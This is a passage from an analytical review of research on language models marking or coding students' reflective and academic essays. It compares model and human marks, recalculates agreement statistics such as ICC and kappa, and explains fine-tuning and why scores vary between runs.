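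The Gibbs marks in Islamabad are a good example. The two averages differ by only 0.04, which Faysal and colleagues describe as "near-perfect consistency". For individual essays, the typical difference depends on the standard deviations (0.98 for the faculty and 1.10 for ChatGPT) and the correlation. Treating the Spearman correlation as an ordinary one gives:

√(0.98² + 1.10² − 2 × 0.73 × 0.98 × 1.10) ≈ 0.77

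ChatGPT's mark typically differed from the faculty's by about three-quarters of a mark. That is only somewhat better than giving every essay the faculty average of 7.38, which would typically have been off by 0.98. ChatGPT gave the same Gibbs mark as the faculty on 12 of the 57 essays.

How much this matters depends on how the teacher uses the marks. Nearly all of these students would clear a pass mark of 5 with either rater. But the choice of rater could change many students' grades if there were a grade boundary at 7.5, because so many essays score close to it.

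It is also hard to tell how much of the disagreement comes from ChatGPT, because Faysal and colleagues don't report how well the three faculty members agreed with each other. They recommend that future studies measure this. All three faculty members also co-wrote the study, and two helped validate the rubric, so they may have had the same advantage over ChatGPT that REFLECT's developers had over later users.

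### Fifty bioscience essays

ChatGPT's slight leniency in Islamabad may be weak evidence about the model itself. Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026) found in *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments* that how researchers present essays can change the average mark by several points and even reverse the direction of the error.

The team, from Cardiff University, the University of Melbourne and Sheffield Hallam University, used GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5.1 Instant to mark 50 essays by first-year bioscience students in the UK. The writing was mainly academic, with each essay answering a scientific question in about 1,500 words. Students also submitted a log of how they had researched and developed the essay, which added a reflective element. One academic had marked each submission on seven criteria, and the researchers chose essays that covered a wide range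 of marks.

They used the ChatGPT website and tested four ways of presenting the essays. The human average was 66.1 out of 100. The table shows how far each model's average was above or below that:

| What the model received | GPT-4o | GPT-5.1 Instant |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric only, each essay in a new chat | +1.2 | −3.6 |
| Rubric only, all essays in one chat | +7.1 | +7.3 |
| Human marks as well | +2 to +4 | +2 to +4 |
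| Human marks and written feedback as well | +5.2 | +2 to +4 |

The difference of 1.2 marks for GPT-4o was not statistically significant. Putting all the essays in one chat, with the same rubric, raised its average by another 5.9 marks. For GPT-5.1 Instant, the same change raised the average by 10.9 marks, and its marking went from severe to lenient. In the British system, where a first-class mark starts at 70, this would lift the average essay from an upper second to a first.

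Kay and colleagues speculate that the increase occurred because the models recalibrated as they marked more essays, but they didn't test whether marks rose over the course of the chat. If GPT-4o also marked the Islamabad essays in a single conversation, something similar could have affected those marks, although the small gap there doesn't suggest a large effect.

Showing the models human marks and feedback didn't solve the problem either. In Cardiff University's *GenAI cannot accurately mark essays in Higher Education* (2026), Kay says the models fell short "even with extensive training". As in Islamabad, this training consisted only of prompting.

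The errors on individual essays were much larger than the average errors. Across all the setups, the models' overall marks ranged from 24 below the human mark to 21 above it. The errors on single criteria were larger still, but they partly cancelled out in the overall mark. For example, GPT-4o's average for content was 16.1 marks too high when it marked all the essays in one chat, and its average for presentation was 8 marks too low when it marked them in separate chats.

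Kay and colleagues were surprised to find that the models came closer to the human averages on the more reflective parts of the assignment. On justification, the models' averages ranged from 7.4 marks below the human average to 3.6 above it. This is mildly encouraging for reflective writing, but only the averages were close, and the Gibbs marks in Islamabad show that averages can be close even when individual students' marks differ.

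### What makes a model harsh or lenient

Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* (2026) covers the bioscience study. Its headline is accurate for the average of these essays but would mislead a teacher with an unusually strong or weak class. According to the researchers' statistical model, the language models would give about 66 to an essay with a human mark of 50, and about 67 to one with a human mark of 80. The same language model can therefore be lenient with weak essays and harsh with strong ones. This pattern is related to central tendency, the habit of giving nearly everyone a middling mark.

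Some of this would happen with a second human marker too, but not most of it. An essay that gets an 80 from one person has often been a little lucky, so the next person will tend to give it less. For every extra mark from the human, though, the models' marks rose by only 0.038 on average. If two human markers' scores had similar spreads and correlated at 0.45, about the level of the poor agreement in the REFLECT replication, the second marker's scores would rise by an average of 0.45.

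The University of Cambridge (2026) also reports this pattern for three newer systems, including versions of Claude and ChatGPT, on more than 750 psychology essays. Human and AI marks matched most often in the upper 50s and low 60s.

The human markers' standards also matter, since a fair model will look harsh next to a generous teacher. This may have happened in an earlier study, *Comparing expert tutor evaluation of reflective essays* (Awidi, 2024), in which ChatGPT marked 108 reflections by first-year engineering students at an Australian university. Depth, analysis, clarity and feedback were each worth up to one point. The tutors' average total was 3.30 out of 4, while ChatGPT's was 2.07 the first time and 2.27 when it scored the essays again. Awidi doesn't name the ChatGPT version but submitted the paper in September 2023, before GPT-4o was released.

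Two academics then reviewed six essays each and concluded that the tutors had often been too generous. The tutors rarely gave a zero, even to students who hadn't met the criterion, so ChatGPT looked severe partly because the tutors were lenient. But the reviewers also found cases where ChatGPT gave a zero to work that deserved at least half a point, and 12 reviews are too few to show which kind of error was more common.

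A larger review of disagreements also found many human errors. Nogales, Denizon and colleagues (2026), in *Benefits of Chain-of-Thought Prompting for Clinical Record Rubric Evaluation*, had models check 79 patient records by Spanish medical students against a list of about 48 yes-or-no items. Their best setup used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and disagreed with the professors on 15% of items. When medical experts reviewed those items, they sided with Claude 63.8% of the time, though they could consult Claude's reasoning before their final decision, which may have swayed them. The items were also simple, such as whether the record mentions a headache. Experts would find it much harder to settle a dispute about how deeply a student had reflected.

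The tutors' generous marking doesn't fully explain the engineering results. ChatGPT also ranked the students differently, so adding a point to everyone's total would not have brought the two sets of marks into line. Its first set of marks correlated with the tutors' at −0.07 for depth, 0.08 for analysis, 0.05 for clarity and 0.21 for feedback. However, the tutors gave so many students full marks that there was little variation to correlate with, especially on analysis, where their average was 0.90 out of 1.

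Awidi nevertheless reports substantial agreement between ChatGPT and the tutors, based on an ICC of 0.728. That figure appears to describe the tutors alone. Its degrees of freedom correspond to 766 essays, the number the tutors marked, while ChatGPT marked only 108. It also equals the Cronbach's alpha that Awidi reports for the tutors' marks on all 766. Cronbach's alpha measures how closely the marks on different criteria rise and fall together, so it can be high even if another rater disagrees.

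In another study of supposedly reflective essays, *Comparing AI and Human Assessment of Academic Writing Skills* (Anistyasari, Hidayati and colleagues, 2025), an unnamed version of ChatGPT was more lenient than the human raters, giving an average of 4.42 compared with their 3.93. Kappa was −0.048, slightly worse than chance. However, the students' actual task was a systematic literature review on computing education, and the rubric assessed scientific writing, so the results are weak evidence of how well ChatGPT judges reflection.

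The statistics in this study are also inconsistent. Anistyasari and colleagues report 72 essays, but their significance tests fit a sample of about 40. With 72 essays, the average difference of 0.497 and its standard deviation of 0.864 would give a t-value of about 4.9, but they report 3.63. The model may still have been lenient, but it isn't clear how many essays the result is based on.

These studies suggest that whether a model looks harsh or lenient depends on where its usual mark falls relative to the human one. In the engineering study, ChatGPT usually gave about half a point on each criterion, well below the tutors' average of more than 0.8, so it looked harsh. In the literature review study, it usually gave marks close to 4.4, so it looked lenient even though the human raters were fairly generous. The single-chat results in the bioscience study show that a model's usual mark can change,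 and it can also depend on the wording of the rubric. Kay and colleagues suspect that labels such as "good", "excellent" and "outstanding" give a model too little information to separate the levels, while experienced teachers may have their own sense of the boundaries.

Scores can also depend on what each rater sees. In *The Validity of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Evaluating Medical Students*, Yokose, Hirosawa and colleagues (2025) compared physicians' and ChatGPT-4's ratings of 11 students' mock consultations in Japan. They ran the model in January 2024, before the release of GPT-4o. The physicians watched videos, while ChatGPT-4 read transcripts, and both had the students' written notes. The median total score was 24 out of 36 from the physicians and 30 from the model.

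The largest gaps between ChatGPT-4's scores and the physicians', two points out of six, were for the written notes and the management plan, both of which the model could read in full. Yokose and colleagues suggest that the physicians compared the notes with what they had seen in the consultation, while the prompt led ChatGPT-4 to judge the notes on their own. Elsewhere, ChatGPT-4 may have been more lenient because a transcript can't show a clumsy physical examination.

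## School reflections coded by a fine-tuned GPT-4o mini in South Australia

Students aged 15 to 18 at a secondary school in South Australia regularly write about how their learning is going, for example after a standardized test or at the end of a term. In *Evaluating Generative AI as a Supportive Analytic Partner in Qualitative Coding*, Marrone, Barthakur and colleagues (2026) studied 14,100 of these reflections from 2018 to 2023. They trained GPT-4o mini to label individual sentences rather than mark whole texts. The model matched the human label on about 82% of the sentences in a test set, but its accuracy ranged from 61% to 91% depending on the label.

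The labels, or codes, cover four parts of metacognition, the awareness and control of one's own thinking:

| Code | Meaning | Example from the students' writing, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Goal setting | Setting specific aims for learning | Hoping to build a larger vocabulary this year |
| Strategy choice | Choosing and using a way of learning | Going through the resources at one's own pace |
| Reflection on learning | Evaluating experiences and results to improve later work | Noticing that most answers on a reading test were wrong |
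| Effort regulation | Persisting despite difficulty or boredom | Pushing oneself to contribute in a group of strangers |

### Getting the coders to agree

The researchers first coded 20 reflections together. Two experts in metacognition then coded 49 more independently, met to discuss their disagreements, and coded another 84. Their kappas were:

| Code | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
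| Goal setting | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Strategy choice | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Effort regulation | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| Reflection on learning | 0.32 | 0.52 |

Marrone and colleagues attribute the remaining disagreements mainly to students' ambiguous phrasing. They added key terms, example sentences and decision rules to the codebook. Coders could now apply the "strategy choice" code only when a student explicitly mentioned a strategy, whereas before they could infer one. In the third round, the coders agreed fully on all four codes.

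That result is hard to interpret because Marrone and colleagues don't report how many reflections the third round included. They then coded 4,631 reflections without reporting another agreement check. By comparison, Minish and colleagues had one annotator recode one in five of the responses that the others labeled alone.

The researchers also kept changing the codebook after they introduced the model. After each round of training, they reviewed samples of its errors and used them to clarify definitions and recode data. This exposed vague definitions that the coders might otherwise have missed. But it could also have shifted the human labels toward distinctions that were easy for the model to learn, which would make its accuracy look better.

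### What the explicit-wording rule left out

The stricter rules made the codes easier to apply, but they also changed what the codes measure. If a student wrote, "I keep the answers covered until I've finished the page," a coder who isn't allowed to infer anything might leave the sentence uncoded, even though it describes self-testing, which is a study strategy. Yet the codebook does count a student's remark about "strategising my homework and assignments better and earlier", which gives very little detail about what the student did.

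Wording matters for the other codes too. "I am planning" counts as goal setting, but "I will do that" doesn't. Phrases like "I noticed" and "I realized that" indicate reflection on learning, but a plain statement that a project improved a skill isn't enough.

These rules are reasonable for producing consistent training data, since coders who guess at unstated meanings will often guess differently. But they also mean that the codes partly measure how well students know the vocabulary of reflection. English is not the first language of roughly a third of the school's students, and some of them may think carefully about their learning without using the expected phrases. I would be especially wary of using the counts to compare students.

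The codebook's definition of effort regulation is about persisting with a task, but the code also covers students who want to procrastinate less or admit to having been lazy with assignments. It therefore identifies sentences about effort, whether or not the student made an effort.

### How fine-tuning works, and why the team chose it

Examples in a prompt affect only the request that contains them. Fine-tuning changes the model itself. Each training example here paired a sentence with its human label. During training, the model calculates how probable each possible output is, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the human label more likely. The usual measure of error is:

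loss = −ln(probability of the human label)

If training raises the probability the model gives the right label from 0.2 to 0.7, the loss falls from 1.61 to 0.36. Over thousands of examples, the model can learn distinctions that aren't stated in the codebook. It can also memorize its training sentences, so researchers have to test it on others. Marrone and colleagues used 80% of their 18,883 labeled sentences for training, 10% for validation during development and 10% for the final test.

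They chose the snapshot gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18 partly because OpenAI let customers fine-tune it. They also cite earlier studies in which small fine-tuned models beat prompted ones at specialized classification. But they don't report testing a prompted model on their own sentences, so we can't tell from their results how much fine-tuning helped.

Other studies do suggest that fine-tuning has an advantage over prompting. Minish and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small relative of BERT, on their software engineering reflections. RoBERTa got all eight indicators right for 38% of responses, compared with 23% for the better of their two prompted models. In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Codebook-Guided Coding of Students' Mathematics Metaphor Responses*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Mistral 7B on 1,568 short answers in which American students compared math to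 a food or an animal. Mistral matched or beat a prompted GPT-4o mini on every measure. But the prompted models in both studies received no scored examples, which probably made the advantage of fine-tuning look larger.

Prompting with many examples can work very well. In *WIP: Reflection Trends in Sequential First-Year Engineering Courses*, Putra, Menekse and Wu (2026) gave a custom version of ChatGPT 240 human-coded reflections as examples. On 123 others, its kappa with human coders was 0.905, slightly above the 0.884 between two humans on an earlier set. They don't name the underlying model. The task was easier in some ways, since the reflections were only one to three sentences long and most of the six codes sorted them by topic, such as software procedures or course organization. Metacognition was one of the rarest codes, and Putra and colleagues don't report agreement on it separately.

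### Accuracy by code

The South Australian test results vary a lot by code. Marrone and colleagues report only percentages, but it is possible to work out the number of sentences behind them:

| Human label | Share of all labeled sentences | Test sentences | Model matched | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal setting | 12.4% | 195 | 178 | 91.3% |
| Strategy choice | 18.9% | 292 | 237 | 81.2% |
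| Reflection on learning | 16.5% | 301 | 203 | 67.4% |
| Effort regulation | 8.7% | 135 | 82 | 60.7% |
| No code | 47.4% | 893 | 788 | 88.2% |
| Total | | 1,816 | 1,488 | 81.9% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because 3.9% of sentences have more than one code. The test seems to leave those sentences out, since its 1,816 sentences are almost exactly a tenth of those with a single code. Sentences with several codes are probably harder to classify, so including them might have lowered the accuracy a little.

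The abstract and conclusion give an overall accuracy of 80.98%, but the results section gives 81.94%, which matches the counts. No whole number of correct answers out of 1,816 gives 80.98%, so that figure may come from another run or another way of counting.

Since 47% of all the labeled sentences have no code, a program that never assigned one would be right about half the time. If the model used each label as often as the humans did, its kappa would be about 0.74, which is decent. It did worse on the sentences that had a code, which matter most to a teacher. It gave the right code to 700 of those 923 sentences (76%) and wrongly assigned a code to 105 of the 893 sentences without one.

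Wrongly assigned codes may be more common in practice. The average reflection has about 11 sentences, so 4,631 reflections should contain roughly 52,000 sentences, yet the labeled dataset has only 18,883. The team removed duplicates and sentences of fewer than five words, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole difference. If most of the missing sentences had no code, uncoded sentences would make up about 80% of a real reflection, and the model would have many more chances to label a sentence as metacognitive when it isn't.

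### Clear codes and rare codes

In South Australia, the model's performance on a code seems to have depended more on how clear the code was than on how common it was. Goal setting was the second-rarest code, but the human coders agreed on it perfectly in the second round and the model handled it best. Reflection on learning was more common, but the humans agreed on it least and the model missed a third of its instances. Effort regulation was both rare and hard to agree on, although with only 135 test sentences, the model's accuracy on it is not clearly lower than on reflection on learning.

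Minish and colleagues found a similar pattern. Hindsight, where a student says what they should have done, appeared in only 15% of responses, but RoBERTa reached an F1 score of 0.86 on it. Students often signal hindsight with phrases like "should have". F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when a model finds most instances of a code and rarely assigns it wrongly. Perspective was more common, at 20%, but its F1 was only 0.60.

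Liu, Zambrano and colleagues (2025), in *Qualitative Coding with GPT-4*, looked more closely at clarity. They used the older GPT-4 Turbo to code math tutoring transcripts, observations that students wrote in Minecraft, and changes that beginners made to their computer programs. With the best prompt for each code, kappa reached 0.70 on 24 of the 34 codes in their tables, though their text says 25. The model recognized questions very well, with kappas of 0.91 and 0.95 in two of the datasets. It did badly on tutors' feedback, where its best kappa was 0.27. Without examples, it counted every "Perfect" as feedback, even when the tutor used the word as filler.

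Without examples, GPT-4 also tended to miss what speakers only implied. It labeled "So we got X minus three equals six" as direct instruction but missed "You want to get another six." This helps explain why a codebook limited to explicit statements suits a model, even if it leaves out some of what students mean.

Liu and colleagues conclude that codes on which people struggle to agree are also hard for GPT-4. That fits their programming data but not their tutoring data. When the human coders first tried to code direct instruction, their kappa was only 0.24, but with examples in the prompt, GPT-4 reached 0.79 against the labels they later agreed on. So an unclear code may be fixable if people can settle their disagreements and give the model examples of what they decided.

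Agreement can also be low because a code is rare. *When LLMs Fall Short in Deductive Coding* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) applied 12 codes to medical students' conversations with a simulated patient. GPT-4o, prompted without examples, reached a kappa of 0.75 on routine questions, which made up 54% of the data. On the eight codes that each covered less than 5% of the data, its kappas ranged from 0.11 to 0.50, and five were below 0.20.

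A shortage of training examples can't explain this, because nobody had trained GPT-4o on these codes. Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Suppose a model finds 90% of the sentences that have a code and wrongly flags 2% of those that don't. Out of 1,000 sentences:

| Sentences with the code | Found | Wrongly flagged | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 10 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 9 | 20 | 0.45 |

The model tells the sentences apart equally well in both cases, but when the code is rare, most of the sentences it flags are false positives.

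Rare codes can also be subtle variants of common ones. GPT-4o had a kappa of 0.15 on questions that test a hypothesis about the cause of an illness, and easily confused them with more ordinary medical questions. Its kappa rose to 0.55 when the researchers gave it only texts with rare codes, let it choose only from those codes and showed it one example of each.

Their second dataset, of students' questions to an AI about their essays, helps separate the effect of overlap between categories from the effect of rarity. Requests for an evaluation or advice were the most common type, with 163 instances, but GPT-4o's kappa was 0.35 because they resembled other kinds of request. Its kappa was 0.61 for questions that offer a choice between options, but there were only four, too few for a precise estimate.

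A fine-tuned model also has fewer examples of rare codes to learn from. In the medical data, an ordinary fine-tuned BERT had a kappa of 0 on four of the rare codes. Giving rare examples more weight during training raised those kappas to between 0.18 and 0.46. Marrone and colleagues don't report trying this weighting for effort regulation.

Newer models still code some themes inaccurately. *Tracing Prompt-Level Trajectories to Understand Student Learning with AI in Programming Education* (2026) reports using GPT-5 to code only eight of twelve themes in students' chatbot messages, because its accuracy on the other four was too low.

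### Finding a goal and judging it

Marrone and colleagues argue that their model can detect whether metacognition is present but not how good it is. The model would probably give "I am planning to improve" the same label as a detailed plan to read five books over the semester. They think that judging whether a goal is realistic and suits the student requires knowledge of teaching and of the classroom that the model lacks, so they would leave such judgments to teachers.

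However, the study never tested whether the model could learn what makes a goal good, because the human labels recorded only whether each code was present. If the coders had rated goals from vague to specific, the team could have trained the model on those ratings in the same way. The Kyushu study had already used GPT-4o to score how specific students' reflections were, with some success.

I find this reply convincing for qualities that are visible in the text. It is less convincing for whether a goal suits a particular student, because no one could judge that from a single de-identified sentence. A model could also be given the student's earlier reflections and test results, but that would be a different system using much more sensitive data. Quality ratings would also need reliable human labels, and these coders had trouble agreeing even on whether a quality was present until they narrowed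 the definitions.

Codes that record only presence could still be useful. Marrone and colleagues suggest a dashboard that shows teachers which students rarely mention strategies or set only vague goals. These codes could show who rarely mentions strategies, but identifying vague goals requires a judgment of quality. Even a missing code needs checking, because if a student writes one sentence about effort, the model has about a 39% chance of missing it.

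### The work behind the automation

The project took about 744 hours between May and November 2024:

| Work | Hours |
|---|---|
| Coding reflections by hand | 150 |
| Building, testing and finalizing the model | 575 |
| Reviewing data and output, writing the codebook and planning classroom use | 19 |

Hand coding 4,631 reflections took 150 hours, or about two minutes each. At that pace, coding the remaining 9,469 by hand would have taken roughly 307 hours, less time than building the model. The model would need to code about 17,800 reflections before it saved any time, nearly twice as many as were left. A second project could reuse some of the work, so it would need fewer reflections to save time.

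The team could also have used far fewer labeled sentences with little loss in average accuracy, which was 71.6% with 100 training examples, 78.8% with 500, 79.9% with 1,000, and only two points higher with about 15,000. At the coders' average pace, labeling 1,000 sentences would take about eight hours, plus time to label a test set. The extra data raised accuracy on goal setting from 83% to 91%, but accuracy on reflection on learning fell from 70% to 67%. *Generating Planning Feedback for Open-Ended Programming Exercises with LLMs* (2025) describes fine-tuning both GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on another small training set, 116 solutions to programming exercises.

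Another way to save labor is to have people review only the doubtful cases. Li, Tang and colleagues used a small fine-tuned model to code 500 medical dialogue turns, then had an expert review the 44 where the model had low confidence or chose a rare code. The review took about 45 minutes and raised the overall kappa from 0.62 to 0.66. When a language model decided those cases instead, kappa stayed at 0.62. The gain from expert review was modest, partly because this method can't catch the first model's confident mistakes on common codes.

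Marrone and colleagues acknowledge that experienced teachers can already spot a sentence about a goal, and they see much of the project's value in the codebook, the labeled data and the partnership with the school. Those are also more likely to last than the fine-tuned model, which works only as long as OpenAI keeps it running.

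## Repeated scoring of the same reflections at a Cleveland medical school

Students at the Cleveland Clinic's medical school write reflective essays for a portfolio in their first, second and fourth years. In *Feasibility of Privacy-preserving Locally Hosted Language Models*, Rejeleene, Byram and colleagues (2026) used GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download, rather than GPT-4o, to score ten of the first-year essays several times each. They concluded that the model's scoring was consistent, but the published scores suggest that it ranked the essays quite differently each time. No human scored the essays, so the study can only test the model's consistency.

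The model scored every essay in three passes, using two rubrics in each pass: REFLECT, which the team calls the clinical rubric, and the Reflection on Action rubric, which it calls the reflective one. The scale ran from 0 (no reflection) to 6 (exceptional or critical reflection) in half-point steps. Of the 13 possible scores, the model used only 4.0, 4.5 and 5.0:

| Essay | Clinical, passes 1–3 | Reflective, passes 1–3 | Average |
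|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0, 4.5, 4.5 | 4.5, 4.5, 5.0 | 4.67 |
| 2 | 4.5, 4.5, 4.5 | 4.5, 4.5, 4.5 | 4.50 |
| 3 | 4.0, 4.5, 4.0 | 4.5, 4.5, 4.0 | 4.25 |
| 4 | 4.5, 5.0, 4.5 | 4.5, 5.0, 4.5 | 4.67 |
| 5 | 4.5, 5.0, 4.5 | 4.5, 5.0, 4.5 | 4.67 |
| 6 | 4.0, 4.5, 4.5 | 4.5, 4.5, 4.5 | 4.42 |
| 7 | 4.5, 4.5, 5.0 | 5.0, 4.5, 4.5 | 4.67 |
| 9 | 4.5, 4.5, 4.5 | 4.0, 4.0, 4.5 | 4.33 |
| 10 | 4.5, 4.5, 4.5 | 4.0, 4.5, 4.5 | 4.42 |

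Essay 8 is missing here because its published row is incomplete. All of its scores are 4.5.

Rejeleene and colleagues base their conclusion on statistical tests that found no significant difference between the passes (p = 0.6) or between the rubrics (p = 1.00). But these tests only detect whether some sets of scores were generally higher than others. Giving each essay a random score between 4 and 5 would usually produce no significant difference either, because the averages would also stay about the same.

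The model also didn't rank the same essays highest each time, as a reliable rater would. On the clinical rubric, essay 1 scored highest in the first pass, essays 4 and 5 in the second, and essay 7 in the third.

### Calculating the reliability

The ICC, the share of score variation that comes from real differences between texts, captures this problem. The calculation below treats all six scores for an essay as repeats:

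1. The average of all 54 scores is 4.51.
2. To measure the variation between essays, take the difference between each essay's average and 4.51, square it, and add up the nine results. Multiply by 6, the number of scores per essay, and divide by 8, one less than the number of essays. The result is 0.1609.
3. To measure the variation within essays, take the difference between each score and its essay's average, square it, and add up the 54 results. Divide by 45, the number of scores minus the number of essays. The result is 0.0546.
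4. ICC for a single score = (0.1609 − 0.0546) / (0.1609 + 5 × 0.0546) ≈ 0.24
5. ICC for the average of six scores = (0.1609 − 0.0546) / 0.1609 ≈ 0.66

A single score has poor reliability and the average of six has moderate, by the labels Grierson and colleagues use. The estimate is rough because there are only nine essays, and the 95% confidence interval for the single score is about 0.03 to 0.63. Combining the rubrics doesn't explain the low ICC, since it is even lower for each one separately (0.18 for the clinical rubric and 0.17 for the reflective one). Adding essay 8 with six scores of 4.5 leaves the ICC at 0.24.

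Two scores for the same essay matched exactly 56% of the time, compared with 55% for two scores for different essays, so the scores do little to distinguish one essay from another. The ICC is above zero mainly because the model never gave the same essay both a 4.0 and a 5.0.

### A cautious model or similar students?

The ICC can be low even when a rater is consistent. The Cleveland model's scores for any one essay never differed by more than half a point, which would be a small error if the essays' scores ranged from 1 to 6. Similarly, when two newer models rated discussion messages in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), they usually gave identical scores on qualities such as respect for groups, but the ICC was fairly low because most messages got the same score.

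Repeated scores can also have a high ICC even when few of them match exactly. In *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026), a GPT model scored 996 short answers three times. Its single-run ICC was 0.935, but its scores on individual items matched exactly only 36% of the time. The answers varied enough that small inconsistencies hardly affected their order.

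Rejeleene and colleagues offer two explanations for the narrow range of scores in Cleveland. One is central tendency, which they suggest may come from the model's agreeableness. The other is that the students' essays were similar in quality.

The second explanation is plausible because these were final portfolio essays, written to the same requirements by students who had completed three practice reflections. A rater may also find it harder to tell apart students of similar ability. *Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses* added GPT-4o to a panel of human physics markers, using a prompt without examples at temperature 0.7. The panel's ICC was 0.89 for the strongest and weakest students but 0.77 for those in the middle. The ICC among the human markers alone fell less, from 0.94 to 0.89.

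There is also good evidence that some models avoid extreme scores. In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) tested this with 597 clock drawings, which clinicians use to screen for cognitive impairment. They chose about 100 drawings for each score from 0 to 5, so a lack of very good or very bad drawings couldn't explain a narrow range of scores. GPT-5, Gemini and Claude still gave too few 0s and 5s. Showing GPT-5 five examples for each score didn't solve the problem. Some of this is unavoidable, since a drawing that deserves a 0 can only be misscored too high, but image models trained on the task reproduced the spread of human scores much better.

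Earlier studies of essay grading found something similar. *Large Language Models in Student Assessment* (2024) reports a "bias towards the middle" in GPT-4's grades, and in *Can AI grade your essays?* (2024), two open models gave scores clustered around the midpoint.

But central tendency isn't universal. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tested for it on four sets of American school essays, using 11 models that didn't include GPT-4o. Two people had scored each essay. Sunkavalli sorted the essays by one person's score and compared the models' scores with the other person's, so that chance errors in the first score wouldn't create a false pattern. All 11 models compressed the scores toward the middle on two of the sets. They showed no such pattern on the third set, and on the fourth they tended to exaggerate the differences.

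GPT-4o did fairly well in a small test of these rater effects. Jiao, Song and Lee (2025), in *Comparing Human and AI Rater Effects Using the Many-Facet Rasch Model*, had ten models and two people score 120 texts by American students of Chinese. The Rasch model estimates each student's ability, each task's difficulty and each rater's severity together, then predicts how much a rater's scores should vary. Scores that vary much less than predicted suggest central tendency. Jiao and colleagues recommend GPT-4o and two other models for their accuracy, consistency and relatively few rater effects.

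I don't think we can tell from the Cleveland scores which explanation is right. "Central tendency" is a slightly odd description, because the scores cluster around 4.5 and the middle of the scale is 3. The model may have been lenient, perhaps because it was prompted to act as "a kind and empathetic advisor". One useful test would be to add some essays that are mostly description. If the model still gave those a 4 or higher, the similarity of the original essays couldn't be the whole explanation. Rejeleene and colleagues plan to test a broader range of essays and compare the model's scores with those of trained faculty.

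Two faculty members rated the model's written feedback, which met an average of 5.48 out of seven quality criteria. But their agreement was low (kappa = 0.21), and a model can write good feedback and still score a reflection badly.

### How consistent is GPT-4o?

The best repeat-scoring evidence for GPT-4o comes from other kinds of student writing. In *Educational justice. Reliability and consistency of large language models*, Rony and Tan (2025) had six models mark 26 business students' essays five times each. GPT-4o's single-score ICC was about 0.75, on the border between moderate and good, and GPT-4o mini's was slightly higher. Both agreed only fairly well with the human marker. GPT-4o mini's marks for the same essay could still differ by as much as 8.5.

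GPT-4o didn't always apply the same criteria either. In one run, it marked "Referencing and Citation" out of 10, and in another it marked "Use of Sources and Referencing" out of 15. Similar totals can therefore come from quite different marking.

In *Test-Retest Reliability of Large Language Models and Their Concordance With Human Experts*, Stadler, Bucichowski and colleagues (2026) used a fixed snapshot, gpt-4o-2024-05-13, at temperature 0 to score 122 medical students' summaries of virtual patients five times on six criteria. The summaries were not reflections, and each criterion had only two or three possible scores.

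With just the rubric and the case, GPT-4o's ICC was 0.92 for the average of five runs. By the Spearman–Brown formula, that is equivalent to about 0.70 for a single run, close to Rony and Tan's result. Fleiss' kappa between the runs was 0.59. With scored examples, the ICC rose to 0.99, or about 0.95 for a single run, and kappa to between 0.92 and 0.94.

Consistency and accuracy didn't always improve together. Adding "Let's think step by step" to a prompt with no examples raised the kappa between runs from 0.59 to 0.94, but GPT-4o still matched the experts' scores only 58% of the time. The match rate reached 67% when the prompt also included three scored examples with reasons for the scores.

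Neither the ICC nor kappa uses the experts' scores, so Stadler and colleagues seem wrong to suggest that a high ICC with a lower kappa indicates a systematic bias relative to the experts. Kappa is more likely lower because the runs often differed by one point, which kappa treats as complete disagreement, and because the ICC describes an average of five runs while kappa compares individual runs.

### Why temperature 0 can give different scores

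Even at temperature 0, identical requests can get different answers because the model's probabilities can change slightly, as Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains.

Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and adds 1230, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1230 + 4, it rounds 1234 down to 1230, and adding the other 4 gives 1230 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and 1230 + 8 rounds up to 1240.

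A company's server processes many users' requests in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which the server adds numbers. The same essay can therefore produce slightly different probabilities at busy and quiet times. Thinking Machines, an AI company, sent an open model the same request 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. When it changed the calculations so that batch size no longer affected their order, all 1,000 answers were the same.

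A tiny change in the probabilities can matter if the model gives a score of 3 a probability of 50.01% and a score of 2 a probability of 49.99%, but it won't matter if 3 has a probability of 90%. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes the same effect, in which rounding reverses the order of two nearly equal options. If the model explains its reasoning before it gives a score, changing a single word early on can also change the rest of the explanation.

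Running a model on a private computer removes the influence of other users but not every source of variation. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) found differences even when requests were sent one at a time, because the software sometimes reused earlier calculations. In Cleveland, random sampling may have mattered more, but Rejeleene and colleagues don't report the temperature they used.

### What averaging can fix

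Averaging several runs reduces random variation. If the Cleveland model's single-score ICC is really 0.24, the Spearman–Brown formula implies that an average of about 13 scores would have an ICC of 0.80. The essays' order would then be fairly stable, but it could still be wrong. Averaging also wouldn't widen the range, since scores between 4 and 5 have an average between 4 and 5.

In general:

error after k runs = error that stays the same + random error / k

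where both kinds of error are variances. Sunkavalli's data give an idea of their relative size. Twelve models scored 977 Brazilian school essays three times each. Of the variation that didn't come from the essays and their topics, only about a fifth was random variation between runs. Most of the rest came from differences in the models' severity and from individual models' reactions to particular essays, which no number of repeated runs would remove.

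These errors can persist even when repeated scores are averaged. In *Assessing instructor-AI cooperation for grading essay-type questions in an introductory sociology course*, Olivos, Kamelski and Ascui-Gac (2025) had GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini score the answers from 70 handwritten exams 100 times under each setting and averaged the results. Both still graded more generously than the human graders when the prompt didn't include model answers.

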